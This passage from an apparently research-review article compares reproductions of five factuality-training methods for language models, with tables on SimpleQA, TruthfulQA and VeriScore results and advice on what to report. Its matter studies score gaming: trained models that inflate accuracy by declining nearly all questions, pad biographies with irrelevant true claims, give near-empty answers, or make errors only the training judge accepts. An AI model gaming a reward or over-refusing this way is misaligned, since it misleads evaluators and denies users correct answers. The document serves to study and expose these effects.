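| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted questions (%) | 1.92 → 4.56 | 2.00 → 5.71 |
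| FactGRPO: biography precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH without retrieval: gain in precision (points) | +1.20 | +0.33 |

(F1 combines the share of claims that the evidence supports with their number.)

FLAME ended with higher precision than standard DPO mostly because its version of DPO reduced precision less. With a 70-billion-parameter model, standard DPO lowered precision from 53.9% to 51.6%, while FLAME's version lowered it from 54.6% to 54.2%. A retest did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. However, the retest used different reward models and a different judge, because the original reward models are not public and OpenAI has retired the original judge. These replacements may explain part of the difference.

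FactAlign produced the clearest success. On 190 prompts, the model its developers released scored 2.7 F1 points higher than its starting model, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.2. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with FactAlign, its F1 fell. They think this happened because they left out the general-purpose data that the original method mixes in.

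FAITH reports a gain of about ten points over its fine-tuned starting point for the full system, but only 1.2 points without retrieval, so most of the improvement seems to come from the retrieved Wikipedia passages rather than the reward. Dong and colleagues also compute precision only over questions that the model appears to know, which excludes invented answers to all the others. The retrained model refused almost no questions, although by its own estimates it did not know the answers to between 17% and 56% of them.

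The FactGRPO run covered only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and trained a small adapter instead of all the weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one, and the result is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

The FactGRPO row also shows that scores from different papers may not be comparable. Both teams started from the same untrained model and scored it with VeriScore, yet one measured a biography precision of 25.9% and the other 35.8%. Their biographies covered different people, among other differences. Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign on a version of the LongFact questions regenerated in 2026, and the new questions changed the scores of identical models by about 19 points.

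### A score that rises because the model declines

KnowRL's score reproduced, but it is misleading because it counts only the questions the model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model declined 10.2% and answered 9 of the other 449 correctly (2.0%). The released KnowRL model declined 93.0% and answered 2 of the other 35 correctly (5.7%). The score nearly tripled even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. With only 35 attempts, one more correct answer would have raised the KnowRL model's score by almost three points.

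Ren and colleagues' results on 300 questions show a milder form of the same effect. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.09% to 2.81%, but their rates correspond to five correct answers both before and after training.

Retraining KnowRL gave very different refusal rates depending on the settings. With the preparatory stage and the learning rate stated in the paper, the policy refused about 0.2% of questions throughout training. Four other runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. Three skipped the preparatory stage. The fourth included it but used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times higher than the paper's. A missing tag in that code also kept much of the reasoning from reaching the fact checker, but fixing this did not prevent the policy from refusing nearly every question.

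### Five methods on one model

For the common tests, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked biographies and answers to other requests for facts, comparing each claim with ten web search results. The counts below are calculated from the published SimpleQA rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when attempted (%) | F-score (%) |
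|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1 | 5.7 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1 | 5.4 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions by declining more often, without giving more correct answers. FactGRPO declined less often, which raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points but more than tripled its wrong answers. Both common measures, accuracy on attempted questions and overall accuracy, can therefore rise because a model has changed how often it answers.

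The F-score is supposed to balance them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, define it as the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. This simplifies to

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Answering one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 5.7%, even a guess with a 3% chance of being right raises the expected score. FactGRPO has the best F-score in the table because it made 398 more attempts than the untrained model and gained 18 correct answers, a success rate of 4.5%.

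Wei, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the F-score can encourage guessing and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of one point, FLAME scores best at −85, the untrained model gets −120 and FactGRPO gets −482. The ranking depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which the team must judge for its own use.

The untrained model answered 41.6% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 23.1% after training with FactGRPO and 17.0% with FAITH. The other three methods scored within two points of the untrained model. The form of the answers also changed with FactGRPO and FAITH.

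### Short answers and irrelevant facts

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Precision with relevance (%) | F1 with relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
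| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

(The last two columns give credit only for supported claims that a language model also considers relevant to the request.)

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies are nearly empty. They average three words and 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's average 274 words. Of the two significant gains, this one is therefore an artifact. Dong and colleagues designed FAITH for short answers, so testing it on biographies is arguably unfair, but Amatya and colleagues consider the test fair because the FAITH paper presents it as a general method for factuality.

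Measured precision also depends on how empty answers are scored. These tests give an answer with no claims a precision of zero. On the requests other than biographies, FAITH's precision is 10.1% with this scoring, but would be 78.1% if its empty answers were left out.

FactGRPO's small gain is in F1 with relevance, where it scores 1.7 points higher than the untrained model. The gain depends on K, the number of supported claims that earns full credit for detail. Amatya and colleagues set K to 20 for biographies. When they used 23, the median claim count with this run included, the gain was no longer significant.

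Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. In an earlier run without the relevance reward, the model said it had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. FactGRPO's reward failed to remove this padding, but the 36% figure doesn't show that the reward caused it, because that share was the lowest among the methods that wrote long answers.

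Giving no credit for irrelevant claims can also reverse a comparison. On the other requests for facts, FactGRPO had a precision of 62.4%, against 61.8% for the untrained model. With that change in scoring, FactGRPO had 47.1% and the untrained model had 49.1%.

### What the reproduction can't show

Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with small adapters and often with less training than the original papers used. The final training stage had little effect, changing the fine-tuned model's accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and its precision on long answers by less than three. FactGRPO's drop on TruthfulQA was already present before reinforcement learning began, when the model scored 23.6%.

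The common test was also unfavourable to FLAME, which calls for fine-tuning a model on its own answers. In the test, the 8-billion-parameter model learned instead from answers by people and by a 70-billion-parameter model. When Amatya and colleagues later scored the outputs with FLAME's own reward, adjusted for length, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Because training didn't raise the reward, the test can't show whether raising it would make a model more truthful.

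The results are therefore good evidence that these recipes don't work reliably when another team applies them at modest cost, but much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning for factuality at full scale.

### How the scorer itself errs

Claim-based scores vary even for identical text. In two runs on the same responses, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the same biographies received different precision scores depending on how a program split them into claims. For example, one sentence says that Wollstonecraft was born in London in 1759, and another dates her *Vindication* to 1790. Only the 1790 date is wrong, so precision is 75% if the sentences are split into four claims, but 50% if each sentence counts as one claim.

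Extraction can be accurate and still cause this variation, because a program can represent every sentence faithfully and still split it into more or fewer claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that 99.8% matched what the response had said, and only 3.2% needed more context to make sense. VeriScore counted song titles as claims in one biography and gave separate credit for nearly identical statements in another.

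The choice of evidence has a larger effect. Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies again, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Most of the difference probably comes from details missing from the articles, since a scorer counts a true claim as false when the evidence doesn't support it.

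To see how often VeriScore was right, two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Both decided that 24 of these weren't claims at all. On the claims where their labels matched, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If P is the measured precision and these rates hold for all claims, the real share of supported claims is

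0.97P + 0.35(1 − P) = 0.35 + 0.62P

With this correction, the untrained model's 35% would be about 57%, and a measured difference of 10 points between two models would correspond to about 6. The correction is rough because the sample was chosen to contain equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and because the error rates may differ between models. If a model trained with one method learns to write claims that search engines easily confirm, its score can rise without it writing more true claims.

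Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since the two annotators agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim in only 78% of cases. The automatic relevance labels had a weakness similar to VeriScore's. They were right about 99% of the claims they kept but only 55% of those they removed, so relevance filtering exaggerates how much padding an answer contains.

Grading is more reliable when the judge has a short reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on two. However, they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers are faulty. In *ListQA* (2026), where each answer is a list of items, a language model's judgments matched people's on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

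Two judges can also agree more closely on one set of questions than on another. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) compared two small judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.93 on SimpleQA but 0.83 on SciQ, a set of science questions, some of which have several valid answers but only one reference answer. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model, up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades changed, but the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

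Abstentions are hard to grade. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on 84 of 100 responses. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labeled the response an abstention. This kind of error can raise accuracy on attempted questions, because a wrong answer labeled as an abstention is not counted as an attempt.

### What to report

A policy's score can improve because it knows more, refuses more often, gives shorter answers or makes errors that the judge misses, and no single score can show which of these happened. Suppose that, before and after training, a team tests a policy on 1,000 held-out questions with an answer key and also has it write biographies. The numbers in this example are invented.

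| Measure | Before | After | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 45% | 28% | Users get fewer correct answers |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 60% | The policy declines far more often |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 70% | An answer, when given, is more reliable |
| Attempted answers that the training judge accepts | 60% | 90% | The reward overstates the improvement |
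| Attempted answers that an unrelated judge accepts | 55% | 78% | Some of the new errors fool only the training judge |
| Claims per biography | 30 | 14 | The biographies say less |
| Supported claims per biography | 15 | 10 | Training has removed true claims as well as false ones |
| Supported and relevant claims per biography | 14 | 7 | More of the remaining truths are padding |

After training, the policy's correct answers fell from 450 to 280 and its wrong answers fell from 450 to 120. Reporting only the third row would show a gain of 20 points but leave out the loss of 170 correct answers. If a correct answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, the trained policy, with 170 fewer correct answers and 330 fewer wrong ones, is better only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 170/330, or about 0.52 points.

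These counts also suggest that the policy is more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. If it had declined 500 more questions at random, it would have lost about 250 correct answers, but it lost only 170. To measure over-abstention directly, the team can make the policy answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

The precision of the biographies rises from 50% to about 71%, but only from 47% to 50% when irrelevant claims get no credit. Most of the apparent improvement comes from true statements that don't answer the request.

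In this example, the answer key is the held-out check. For short answers, a program can compare the model's answers with the key, as in Zhou's experiments. Among attempted answers, the gap between the judge's score and the truth grows from 10 to 20 points. The unrelated judge is closer to the truth, with a gap that grows only from 5 to 8 points, but it also accepts some wrong answers, so it can't replace the key.

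A judge from another model family isn't fully independent if it relies on the same claim extractor and search engine as the training judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models for training and final scoring, but both used VeriScore with web search. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the policy to that system's quirks. A final check with a different evidence source would test this better.

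The trained and untrained models should answer the same questions, and the same scorer should grade both in one session. When Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points, so a gain of that size from a single run is weak evidence of improvement. The test should also include several kinds of task, because *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily predict its score on another.

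For long answers, people still need to check a sample. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per response, so checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost about $800. The sample should include both claims the scorer accepted and claims it rejected, and the people checking them shouldn't know the scorer's verdicts or which model wrote each answer.
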